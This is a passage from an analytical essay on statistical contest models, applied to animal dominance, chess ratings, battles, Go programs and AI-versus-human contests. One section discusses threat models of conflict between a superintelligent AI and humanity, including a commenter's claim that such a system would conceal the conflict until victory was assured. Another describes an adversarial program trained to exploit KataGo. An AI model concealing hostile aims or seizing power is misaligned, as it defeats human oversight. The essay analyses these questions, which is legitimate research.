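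The exact value of the hyenas' depth, about 100, also deserves little weight, because a depth of 200 would predict nearly the same results. At a depth of 100 the curve is almost a step, and the higher-ranked animal wins about 99% of the time at nearly any gap. It is safe to conclude that hyenas have a very clear pecking order.

### Expected and actual scores in chess

Chess allows a more direct test because players have official ratings before they play, so we can compare their expected scores with their actual scores. ChessBase's *What's Wrong With the Elo System?* examines 22,150 games from 2017 to 2019 in which a player rated in the 1900s faced one in the 1400s. The higher-rated players' official expected score was 92%, but they scored 86.6%.

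The official figure already includes some protection for the favourite, because FIDE's 400-point rule treated any larger gap as 400 points when calculating rating changes. These players were roughly 500 points apart, a gap at which the Elo formula gives the stronger player an expected score of 94.7%. The weaker players scored 13.4%, about two and a half times the expected 5.3%. FIDE has since dropped the rule, at least for its strongest players. The change stops a grandmaster from collecting rating points by beating much weaker opponents, but it also makes ratings depend more on the part of the curve with the least data.

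According to *Ratings Are Broken*, the statistician Jeff Sonas found that lower-rated players were already scoring more upsets in 2012 than Elo predicts, and that the excess has grown since.

Either a flatter link function or a badly spaced rating scale would explain this. Sonas traced most of the problem to ratings below 2000, and in March 2024 FIDE adopted his remedy, which compressed ratings between 1000 and 2000 into the range from 1400 to 2000 and left higher ratings unchanged. If we apply this change to the games from 2017 to 2019, a player rated 1950 moves to 1970 and one rated 1450 moves to 1670, so the gap shrinks from 500 points to 300. The Elo formula gives 85% for a 300-point gap, close to the actual 86.6%. The old results therefore need not count against the logistic curve.

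Games between near equals could show whether the scale was badly spaced or only the tail of the curve was wrong. If the scale was badly spaced, then among players below 2000, a favourite rated 100 points higher on the old scale should have scored 59%, as if the gap were 60 points. If only the tail was wrong, the favourite should have scored 64%, as the formula predicts.

Ken Regan, who wrote the Buffalo notes, checks ratings against the quality of players' moves, which doesn't depend on who their opponents are. One measure is how often a player chooses the move that a strong chess program ranks first. When he plotted this rate against ratings, it followed a curve in games from 2010 to 2019 but a straight line in games from the second half of 2024, after the correction. A second measure, the average size of a player's errors, still curved below 1800, perhaps because of the way he scales errors.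 The check depends on Regan's belief that such measures should follow a straight line when plotted against skill.

Ratings can also be out of date. During the pandemic, young players improved by playing online while FIDE rated only in-person games. A teenager who plays at a 1900 level but is still rated 1500 will beat many players rated 1900, and each win will look like a large upset. Such errors make the curve look flatter than it is. Suppose the measured gap is 500 points, but the true gap is equally likely to be 300 or 700. The weaker player then scores 8.4% on average, instead of 5.3%, even though the Elo formula holds exactly for the true gap.

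### Draws and winning positions

In top-level correspondence chess, where players have days to consider each move and may use chess programs, draws are so common that ability and results are almost unrelated. Austin Lockwood, services director of the International Correspondence Chess Federation, told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that nearly all games between highly rated players are now draws, and that strong players struggle to beat even weaker ones. The federation commissioned a new rating system from the statistician Mark Glickman in 2021 and adopted it in 2023.

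When draws are this common, a gap in Elo points is a poor guide to who wins the decisive games. Suppose one player wins 4% of games, loses 1% and draws the rest. If a draw counts as half a win, the player's expected score is 51.5%, equivalent to a lead of just 10 Elo points, and the player seems barely better. If draws are left out, the player wins four games out of five, equivalent to a lead of 241 points, and seems clearly better. Where a draw is enough for the weaker side, as it is for a defender who only has to survive, even clear superiority may help the stronger side very little.

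Regan has also studied how an advantage during a game relates to the result. The notes in University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Tuesday* (2025) use more than 100,000 positions from games between players rated within 10 points of 2000. A chess program valued each position in units of roughly one pawn, and Regan plotted the score that players went on to achieve from positions of similar value. The points lie very close to a logistic curve that levels off at about 0.025 and 0.975, the same shape as Jerdee and Newman's curve with luck at 0.05. Even from apparently hopeless positions, players scored about 2.5%, which could mean winning one game in 40 or drawing one in 20.

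This floor applies to an advantage on the board between equally rated players, not to a gap in ability. Regan also warns that he counted many positions from the same game as if they were independent, which makes the fit look more certain than it is. He also found that the slope of the curve changes with the players' level, so the same lead in material gives beginners and masters different expected scores. He contrasts this with the rating curve, which is meant to depend only on the difference between two ratings. A formula that predicts the probability of winning from an advantage for one group of players may therefore fail for another.

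### Battles and basketball

A chess rating comes from past results, so it can't show whether the chance of winning depends on the ratio or the difference of some independently measured strength. For that we need contests in which researchers can count what each side brought. Hwang used the number of soldiers in 315 European battles of the seventeenth century and compared the two forms by means of a formula that contains both:

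p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x^(1−θ) − y^(1−θ))/(1−θ)))

Here x and y are the sizes of the two armies. At θ = 0 this is the difference form, and as θ approaches 1 it becomes the ratio form. Hwang estimated θ at 1.13 with a standard error of 0.22, which is consistent with the ratio form and more than five standard errors from the difference form. The recorded results are about 300,000 times as likely under the best-fitting ratio form as under the best-fitting difference form. But the ratio form correctly predicted the winner in 213 battles, and the difference form in 206. Hwang favours the ratio form only tentatively.

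The estimated decisiveness was 0.70, so an army twice the size of its opponent would win 62% of the time if the armies were otherwise equal. For 188 battles of the Second World War the estimate was 3.42, which would give a side with twice the strength a 91% chance. The higher estimate may partly reflect better measurement rather than more decisive warfare, because the Second World War data measure "combat power", which is broader than the number of soldiers. Those data give only the ratio between the two sides, not separate figures for each, so Hwang could not test the difference form on that war.

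Numbers are also only part of an army's strength. Rotte and Schmidt (2002) studied battles since 1600 and found that better leadership raised the attacker's chance of success by 45 percentage points and better morale by 27. Raising the ratio of attackers to defenders by one, for example from 2 to 3, added only about 5 points. However, the historians who scored leadership and morale knew who had won, and may have credited the winners with both. Other researchers who used the same data argue that this bias cannot be severe, because most of the factors the historians scored were only weakly related to victory.

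Jia and colleagues also note that a team's results may affect its effort. A basketball team that has secured first place may rest its best players, which makes strength look less useful than it is. A team with no hope of reaching the playoffs may stop trying, which makes its opponents look stronger. To limit these effects in NBA data, Hao Jia removed games played after 31 March and games in which one team led by at least 20 points after three quarters. The remaining games favoured the bell-curve link function over the logistic and ratio forms. Removing the most one-sided games may be necessary to measure effort properly, but it also discards the games most informative about large gaps in ability.

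Earlier attempts to choose between the logistic and bell curves reached conflicting results. Jia and colleagues recount that Burke and Zinnes preferred the bell curve in 1965 from three data sets, while Hohle preferred the logistic curve in 1966 from six. In 1983, Batchelder concluded that a reliable test would need an unrealistic amount of data. Stern compared the two curves on the 1986 National League baseball season and found very little difference.

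### Why large gaps remain uncertain

Organisers usually pair opponents of similar strength, so few games show what happens at very large gaps in ability, and the estimation method can't make up for the missing games. According to Jia and colleagues, the standard method can produce ratings only if, however we divide the competitors into two groups, someone in each group has beaten someone in the other. If professionals have won every game against amateurs, the best-fitting gap between the groups is infinite. Jerdee and Newman use a prior, which keeps the gap finite but partly determines its size.

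Even 10,000 straight wins by the stronger side would not rule out a low luck floor, such as one in 5,000.

When an upset occurs at a large gap in scores, the most likely explanation may be that a score is wrong. Suppose 1% of the players with low ratings are really as good as their opponents, because they have improved or have returned to the game after a long absence. At a measured gap of 1,200 points, the Elo formula gives the weaker player one chance in a thousand. The misrated players win half of their games, which raises the total to about six upsets per thousand games, five of them by misrated players. However large the gap, the share of upsets never falls below 0.5%. This is exactly Jerdee and Newman's curve with luck at 0.01, even though the extra upsets here come from wrong ratings rather than coin tosses.

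A researcher could distinguish luck from inaccurate ratings by following the players who caused the upsets. If they were lucky, they should go on losing to much stronger opponents as often as other players with the same rating. If they were underrated, the same few players should keep winning and their ratings should climb.

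## Experiments that match AI systems against people

Chess programs let anyone play against an opponent far above their own level, which people otherwise seldom do. Robert Miles, who explains AI safety to a general audience, compared a conflict between humanity and a superintelligent system to a chess game between an amateur and a grandmaster. He argued that discussing the details of such a fight was pointless because nobody can expect to beat a superior opponent. The blogger titotal replied in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* that the analogy assumes equal forces. Chess players start with the same pieces, whereas an AI system that came into conflict with humanity early on might have far fewer resources. Chess players of unequal skill have long made their games fairer by playing at "odds", where the stronger player starts with some pieces missing.

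### An amateur with an extra queen

titotal played Stockfish 14, one of the strongest chess engines, at several material handicaps to see how many extra pieces an amateur needs to win. Stockfish had an estimated rating of 3549, and titotal's was about 1100, converted from online ratings. With equal pieces, the Elo formula gives a player that far behind one chance in 1.3 million of winning.

| Stockfish plays without | Games | titotal's results | Rating titotal inferred for an 1100 player with this help |
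|---|---|---|---|
| a knight | a few | lost all | none given |
| a rook | about 50 | one win, one draw | 2750 |
| two bishops | 4 | two wins | 3549 |
| a queen | 10 | one loss | 3900 |

The last column converts pieces into Elo points. On these figures, a queen is worth about 2,800 points to an amateur, two bishops about 2,450 and a rook about 1,650.

titotal won by avoiding blunders and exchanging pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, in which a pawn is worth 1 and a queen 9, a player with an extra queen starts with 39 points against 30, an advantage of 30%. Once both sides have exchanged their bishops and knights, the count is 27 against 18, an advantage of 50%, and fewer pieces are left to set traps with. An extra rook helped much less, because a rook usually stays in its corner until late in the game. By then Stockfish had often won back most of the missing material.

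The exchange rate is very rough. Two wins in four games are compatible with a true chance between 7% and 93%, so the value of the two bishops is uncertain by about 450 points either way. titotal put the win rate at rook odds at about 2%, which would imply a rating nearer 2870 than 2750. All the values depend on the figure of one in 1.3 million, which comes from the far tail of the logistic curve. titotal suspected that the true chance was much lower, which would make every piece worth more.

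Chess players raised the more serious objection that Stockfish isn't designed to play at a disadvantage. It looks for the move that works best against the best replies. Without a queen, every move loses against those replies, so it has no good way to pick the moves that an amateur is most likely to answer badly. A human master who gives odds avoids exchanges and complicates the position. titotal's father, a strong club player but far weaker than Stockfish, won many games in which he gave the young titotal a queen. The experiment shows that one amateur with an extra queen can beat Stockfish, but an engine built to play from behind might do much better.

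### Engines trained to play from behind

The developers of Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network chess engine, have since built versions for odds play that are tuned to opponents who make human mistakes. These programs had played more than a million games online by December 2025. In blitz, where each player has only a few minutes, a person now needs to be close to the level of an International Master (a rating of about 2400) to break even against Leela when it starts without its queen.

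Blitz favours computers, so a match in Jerusalem in November 2025 gave the human players more time. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, 19 strong players each played two games against Leela at a chess club. They had 90 minutes per game plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela played at blitz speed on two home computers, one of which ran up to 12 games at once. The organisers offered prize money for wins and draws and ruled out cheating.

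Leela started 31 of the 38 games without a rook. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, a score of 71% against opponents with an average rating of 2166. We would expect that score from a player rated 2321, with a margin of error of just over 100 points. Leela also won both games it started without one knight, including one against an International Master rated 2463. In the other five games, it started without either knight and won one, drew three and lost one.

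Most of the players at rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often better than their official ratings, so the estimate of 2321 for Leela may be too low. But players who won in the first round moved on to knight odds, which helped Leela's score in the second round of rook games by removing the most successful players.

Beating Leela with an extra rook required very accurate play. Lichess, the website that hosted the games, rates accuracy by comparing a player's moves with an engine's analysis. Nobody won with an accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with 90% to 92%. Leela kept positions so complicated that its opponents eventually overlooked something or ran short of time.

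Based on this match and earlier games, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that, at classical time limits, its engine would be evenly matched with a human rated about 2400 when giving rook odds and about 2600 when giving knight odds. The knight-odds estimate is based on little evidence from Jerusalem, where only two players tried those odds.

### A handicap as a shift of the gap

A contest model can represent a handicap by subtracting it from the gap:

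p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(d − h)/400))

The contest is even when the value of the handicap, h, equals the stronger side's lead at equal forces, d, both measured in Elo points. If a player leads by 1,400 points and gives up material worth 1,000, the remaining 400-point lead gives them a 91% chance of winning. In the Bradley-Terry model, the handicap divides the stronger side's strength by 10^(h/400), or about 316 for a 1,000-point handicap.

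With a fixed handicap h, the stronger side's chance of winning still tends to 1 as the ability gap d grows. titotal argues that some imbalances are too large for any intelligence to overcome. In chess, for example, a lone king cannot give checkmate however well it is played. The model can represent such a case only if h is infinite. Smaller handicaps can also become impossible to overcome once the stronger side plays as well as the game allows, because d then stops growing.

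The value of a handicap also depends on the players' skill. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimates that a knight is worth about 1,000 Elo points when the weaker player is near International Master level. It is worth about 600 points between players rated 2400 and 1800, meaning that their game is even if the stronger player gives up a knight. The value falls to about 400 between players rated 1800 and 1400, 300 between 1400 and 1100, and perhaps 50 between average eight-year-olds. Weak players blunder pieces so often that starting with one fewer hardly matters.

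We can compare the two engines by calculating the rating at which a player would break even against each of them.

| Engine and missing pieces | Opponents | Engine's score | Break-even rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a queen | titotal, about 1100 | 10% | about 720 |
| Stockfish, two bishops | titotal | 50% | about 1100 |
| Stockfish, a rook | titotal | 98% | about 1780 |
| Leela, two knights, classical | average 1743 | 50% | 1743 |
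| Leela, a rook, classical | average 2166 | 71% | 2321 |
| Leela, a rook, blitz | average 2714 | 75% | 2909 |

At rook odds, Leela's break-even rating in the classical games is about 540 points higher than Stockfish's. If Leela is about as strong as Stockfish 14 at equal forces, playing without a rook lowers Stockfish's strength by about 1,770 points and Leela's by about 1,230. The difference is larger at queen odds, where Stockfish breaks even with a player rated about 720 and Leela, in blitz, with one rated close to 2400. Different opponents and time limits account for part of this. In the last two rows of the table, the time limit makes a difference of about 600 points at rook odds, but subtracting that much from the difference at queen odds still leaves more than 1,000 points.

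The Jerusalem results are also weak evidence that h varies even for one engine. Against titled players, Leela performed like a player rated 2417. By subtraction, its performance against the others was about 2210. A constant shift would give the same figure for both groups, but the difference is a little under two standard errors, so it could be chance. The Leela Chess Zero project explains the difference by saying that weaker players accept early draws by repetition, while stronger ones play on. The match results don't support this, because titled players drew 5 of their 17 games and the others drew 3 of 14.

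A resource advantage therefore does not make up for a fixed difference in ability. An estimate based on one opponent can be wrong by 1,000 points for another of similar overall strength that has learned to play from behind. This weakens titotal's reassuring result, but a large enough resource advantage can still outweigh greater ability, since Leela still loses to strong players when it starts far enough behind.

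titotal did not claim that the chess figures carry over to a real conflict. The real world has secrets, new technology and shifting alliances, all of which favour the more intelligent side. On the other hand, an AI system that people discovered early might depend on them for electricity and computers while facing all the world's armies. A commenter on the post objected that a superintelligent system would not reveal a conflict until it had already secured victory. If so, the more capable side chooses the moment of the contest and thereby the size of the handicap, whereas in a chess match the players agree on it beforehand.

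### A predicted ceiling near human level

Chess involves no chance, and computers had a lot of room to improve beyond the best human players. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that many real tasks are like this. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that some tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning mistakes that nobody can avoid because the outcome is partly random, and that people already perform close to that limit.

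Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They admitted that the predictions needed more precise wording, and they were unsure how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience in persuasion or poor calibration in forecasting. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

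In a contest model, Narayanan and Kapoor's claim means that skill has a low ceiling, so there is hardly any room to be better than a good human team. This is different from saying that luck decides the contest, since two people who forecast the same election face the same random events.

### Persuasion

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI models out-persuaded political consultants and people with a financial incentive to persuade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested AI systems against a wider range of human experts. Their four experiments covered 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people.

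In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or human persuader, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was an AI or a human. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics. A persuader's effect is the difference in final agreement between the participants who talked to it and the control group, adjusted for their starting views.

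| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, they could talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Two four-hour sessions raised their effect by one point, which could easily be chance. The 4.1 figure compares them only with AI conversations from the same experiment. On that basis, the AI's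 lead before coaching was 6.0. No individual human persuader scored reliably higher than the AI average.

The AI systems were clearly more persuasive than the human groups on average, but they failed to win over about half of the participants who initially opposed the proposal. Among these participants, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

The AI's lead came from speed. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7. Its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all human and AI groups, the size of the effect closely tracked the number of claims, more so than the number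 of accurate claims.

These three experiments don't test the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it, because participants gave up nothing by changing their opinion about a policy. The fourth experiment comes closer. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests of this kind because people often give to charity voluntarily, so even forfeiting £20 is weak evidence of whether AI could talk someone into a dangerous act. Their objection applies to this experiment too, since participants could give up at most £1.

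The results count against the reasoning behind the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines are faster than people but consider speed irrelevant in most areas. In typed persuasion, speed accounted for the AI's whole lead over the coached debaters. Someone who regards slow typing as a minor human weakness could say the tie at equal speed supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but a political campaign has no reason to slow its AI down. People might also have done better working in a team and pasting in prepared text, but the researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written messages. The prediction allows people both teams and simple tools.

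The best human persuaders are therefore less persuasive than it is possible to be in short typed conversations between strangers, but the experiments don't show how much more persuasion is possible. The ordinary AI made three times as many claims as the slowed-down AI, which raised agreement by four more points. Tripling the number again, to more than 100 claims in 15 minutes, would add about four more points if the pattern continued, but readers may be unable to take in that much.

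The AI's lead over humans in changing opinions also shrank with time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months.

### Forecasting

Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares AI systems with "Pros", forecasters it selects for their track records. In February 2026, it reported a projection that AI systems would overtake the Pros by mid-2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

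A tournament that ran from January to April 2026 suggests that AI programs are quickly catching up with expert human forecasters. Metaculus combined the forecasts of ten professional forecasters into one team forecast, did the same for the best AI forecasting programs, and compared the two teams on 99 questions. A score of zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means that the AI team did worse. The AI team scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), compared with −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The human team was more accurate on 64% of the questions, but when the AI team won, it often did so by a larger margin. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still finished above every AI program.

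Of these contests, this one tests the prediction about forecasting most closely, because it used trained humans and combined their forecasts. The test is inexact because the questions also covered matters such as car sales and stock market listings, and because taking the median of ten forecasts is not the same as letting a team discuss them. The result was a statistical tie, with the human side slightly ahead. That fits the prediction, but it also fits a steady rise in AI accuracy that happened to reach the human level that spring.

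The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest open to the public. In the spring of 2026, human entrants came first and second and an AI program third, according to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. During the summer Cup, forecasters on Metaculus gave AI a 15% chance of winning, but an AI program won on 5 September. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI programs also took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his program.

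The win is weaker evidence than it sounds. A Cup has only about fifty questions, and luck plays a large part in who finishes first. If ten equally good entrants had a serious chance and five of them were AI programs, AI programs would take the top two places 22% of the time. The competition is also weaker than the number of entrants suggests. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that one of Metaculus's own programs ranked 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring Cup, but also 33rd against the 54 who had answered most of the questions. The scoring rewards forecasters who are close to the truth for longest, which favours programs that can update at any hour. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

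The Cup also does not match the prediction's wording, because its entrants compete individually, are not necessarily the world's best, and answer questions on many subjects besides geopolitics.

A third comparison uses superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting research. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and used a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer systems. It planned to collect a new round of human predictions in autumn 2026.

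Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although research shows that teams do better. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is directly relevant to a prediction about teams. Good Judgment also points out that AI systems may be accurate because they are given market prices with some of the questions. One model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, compared hundreds of forecasters on the benchmark with the market prices and, after correcting for the number of tests, found none that clearly beat the prices. The two that came closest were an AI system and the superforecasters' median.

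*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, says that their predictions about forecasting and persuasion are already false or soon will be. That is premature for forecasting, because they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams, and none of these contests shows it doing so. AI could match such teams even if its ceiling were just above human level. It may also still be behind on some kinds of question. Experts whom Alexander consulted for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought that AI remained worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

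### How much room is left above the best forecasters

If the ceiling on forecasting accuracy is just above human level, AI forecasters should soon stop improving. Alexander's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, on Astral Codex Ten, discusses Daniel Reeves's case for such a low ceiling. A 2010 study by Reeves and his co-authors found that prediction markets, where people bet on events, were only 3% more accurate than simple statistical models for sports results and 6% more accurate for films' box office takings. Most of the remaining variation may have been unpredictable.

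Alexander replies that sport is an unusually bad place to look for large differences in forecasting skill, because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams even. He uses the Brier score, the average squared error of a probability forecast, to compare how much good forecasters improve on giving everything a 50% chance. The improvement was 0.04 in the sports data and 0.13 for the Pros on Metaculus, whose questions are mostly geopolitical. People can therefore predict politics better than we would expect from the sports results, but we can't infer from this how much better anyone could get.

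To put rough numbers on the limit, Alexander uses a scale on which GPT-4 scores 0, the best AI forecasters about 30, professional superforecasters about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. He then asks where AI would end up if its lead over people matched some earlier advance:

- 56, if it matched the lead of prediction markets over simple models;
- 65, if it matched the lead of Samotsvety, an exceptionally successful forecasting team, over ordinary superforecasters;
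- 85, if it matched the lead of chess engines over the best human players.

The chess estimate is based on handicaps. When computers first beat the world champion, a one-pawn handicap was enough to give the human the advantage again. Alexander estimates that it would now take 2.4 pawns, which he rounds up to three. He calls his arithmetic rough, and the result depends largely on which comparison is chosen. He also estimates a roughly 70% chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters.

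Even the highest of these scores would look modest on a single question. Suppose a market run by top human forecasters gives an event a 50% chance, and the event is going to happen. Alexander calculates that AI forecasters at the three levels would give it 54%, 56% and 62% on average. Their advantage in a contest is larger than these figures suggest. If a well-calibrated forecaster always departs from 50% by the same amount, it must say either 64% or 36% each time to average 54%, and it picks the right side in 64% of cases. That is equivalent to a lead of 100 Elo points over the market. At the highest level, it would pick the right side about 75% of the time, equivalent to a lead of a little under 190 points.

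## When a lower-rated player beats a higher-rated one

In a contest model with one score per player, a win for the lower-rated player is always an upset. In real contests, the lower-rated player is sometimes the favourite. Collecting more results doesn't correct the ratings, because no single number per player fits those results.

### Why one number can't describe a cycle

Suppose A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. If a link function rises with the gap in scores and gives equal players equal chances, the player with the higher score is always the favourite. A's score must then be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, which is impossible. The argument depends only on which player is the favourite in each pairing, so it applies to the logistic, normal and Cauchy curves, with or without a luck floor.

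In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) give rock, paper, scissors as the simplest case of a cycle. Elo's method gives all three the same rating and predicts 50% for every pairing, although paper always beats rock. They also prove that Elo ratings can reproduce a set of win probabilities if and only if, for every three players, the odds of A against B, B against C and C against A multiply to 1. This condition restates I. J. Good's rule for chains of opponents. When A is favored over B, B over C and C over A, all three odds are greater than 1, so their product can't equal 1.

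### Two versions of AlphaGo and a rival program

Cycles also occur in games of skill. Balduzzi and colleagues looked at published results for seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and a rival Go program called Zen. One version of AlphaGo relied on its value network, which estimates who is winning, and another on its policy network, which proposes moves. The value version usually beat the policy version, the policy version always beat Zen, and Zen usually beat the value version.

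| Pairing | Observed win rate of the first program | Elo's prediction | Prediction with a cyclic term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo ratings give the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings because they are fitted to each program's total score against the whole field, not its score against any one opponent. In games among these three, the policy version averages 65%, the value version 55% and Zen 30%. The policy version gets the highest rating because it wins every game against Zen, even though it loses most of its games to the value version. Without Zen, the value version would rank first with 70%. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that adding copies of an opponent an agent beats inflates its rating in the same way.

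Their remedy gives each player two extra numbers, u and v, and adds a cyclic term to the gap:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b + u₁v₂ − v₁u₂)))

Here a and b are the two players' scores, in units of about 174 Elo points, and the subscripts 1 and 2 refer to the first and second player. Swapping the players reverses the sign of the cyclic term, so their chances still add up to 1. We can picture u and v as a player's coordinates on a map. If rock, scissors and paper lie at equal distances from the centre and 120 degrees apart, each gets the same bonus against the next one round the circle. Moving them further out increases the bonus.

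For the three Go programs, we can split the new model's predictions into a gap in scores and a cyclic bonus. The policy version's score is about 125 Elo points above the value version's and 385 above Zen's. The bonus of about 290 points goes to the value version against the policy version, to the policy version against Zen, and to Zen against the value version. The value version therefore has a predicted advantage of about 165 points over the policy version, because its bonus is larger than the 125-point gap in their scores.

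Across all eight programs, the typical error in a predicted win rate falls from about 11 percentage points to 5. The log loss, another measure of error, falls from 1.41 to 1.27. Some improvement was inevitable, because the model has sixteen extra numbers to fit 28 pairings. The three pairings in the table account for about three fifths of Elo's total squared error, so the Elo ratings worked fairly well for most of the others.

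A cycle also changes which program it is best to choose. Suppose two people each secretly pick one of the three programs to play for them. At the observed win rates, the safest strategy is to pick at random, with probability 5/8 for the value version, 2/8 for Zen and only 1/8 for the policy version, although it has the highest rating. Balduzzi and colleagues use a game of this kind in another proposal, Nash averaging, which rates agents in a way that extra copies can't distort.

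### Failures without a cycle

A set of results is transitive if it contains no cycles, so that we can rank the players with each one favoured against everyone below. Bertrand and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Limitations of Elo* that real games may be transitive without fitting the Elo formula. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. The formula then predicts that A will beat C 69% of the time. If A beats C 95% of the time instead, the ranking is still clear, and a different link function could fit the results.

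Sometimes no link function can make one score per player fit the results. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B beats C every time. If they all play each other equally often, A wins 57.5% of its games and B wins 72.5%, so Elo's method rates B above A even though A is the favourite when they meet. Rating A above B doesn't fit either, because a player with a higher score than B should do at least as well as B against C. Bertrand and colleagues propose two scores per player, which they call skill and consistency. In this example, B is the more consistent player because it always beats C, the weakest of the three.

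Picking a champion by its average results can lead to the wrong choice for a particular opponent. In the example, B has the better record against the field, but A would be the better choice for a match against B.

### The case that cycles fade at the top

Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that cycles matter less among the strongest players. They compare a game to a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how much cycling there is among players at that level. The top is wide in the middle, where players have many different styles and weaknesses, and narrows towards the tip.

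In a game like Go or chess, no opponent can beat perfect play on average if the players take turns to go first. Perfect players therefore can't form a cycle, so the range of cycles must eventually narrow as players approach perfection. If top programs were close to perfect, ratings would be most reliable for the agents that interest AI forecasters. But a program can be far better than any human and still be far from perfect, and we can't tell from this argument how close it has to come before the cycles disappear.

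### Training an opponent to beat one Go program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such a cycle at the highest level of play. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

The adversary played by the same rules as KataGo. In training, it could submit any position to KataGo's neural network and receive the output, but it had no access to the network's weights, which stayed fixed. It learned from games against KataGo instead of the self-play that ordinary Go programs learn from. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against weak, early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

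The first adversary took only 0.13% as much computing power to train as KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search (looking ahead) by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. After Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

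The researchers repeated the attack on the protected program and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often falls only one move before the capture. Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

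The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo program when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. That win rate corresponds to a lead of about 620 Elo points. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it examined 10 million positions before each move, a search that takes more than an hour on good home hardware.

Yet the adversary plays Go badly. A novice on the research team beat it, and it then earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level, in more than 2,300 games against the public on a Go server. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. Wang and colleagues present this cycle as evidence against the view that strong players are seldom part of one.

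The two views are partly compatible. Programs that became strong by beating other strong programs may well form an orderly ranking among themselves. The adversary comes from outside that group, since it never learned to play Go well. Giving KataGo more search also reduced the adversary's win rate, as we would expect if better play leaves less room for cycles, but the reduction was slow. When Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions it had misplayed with a million, it chose a losing move every time.

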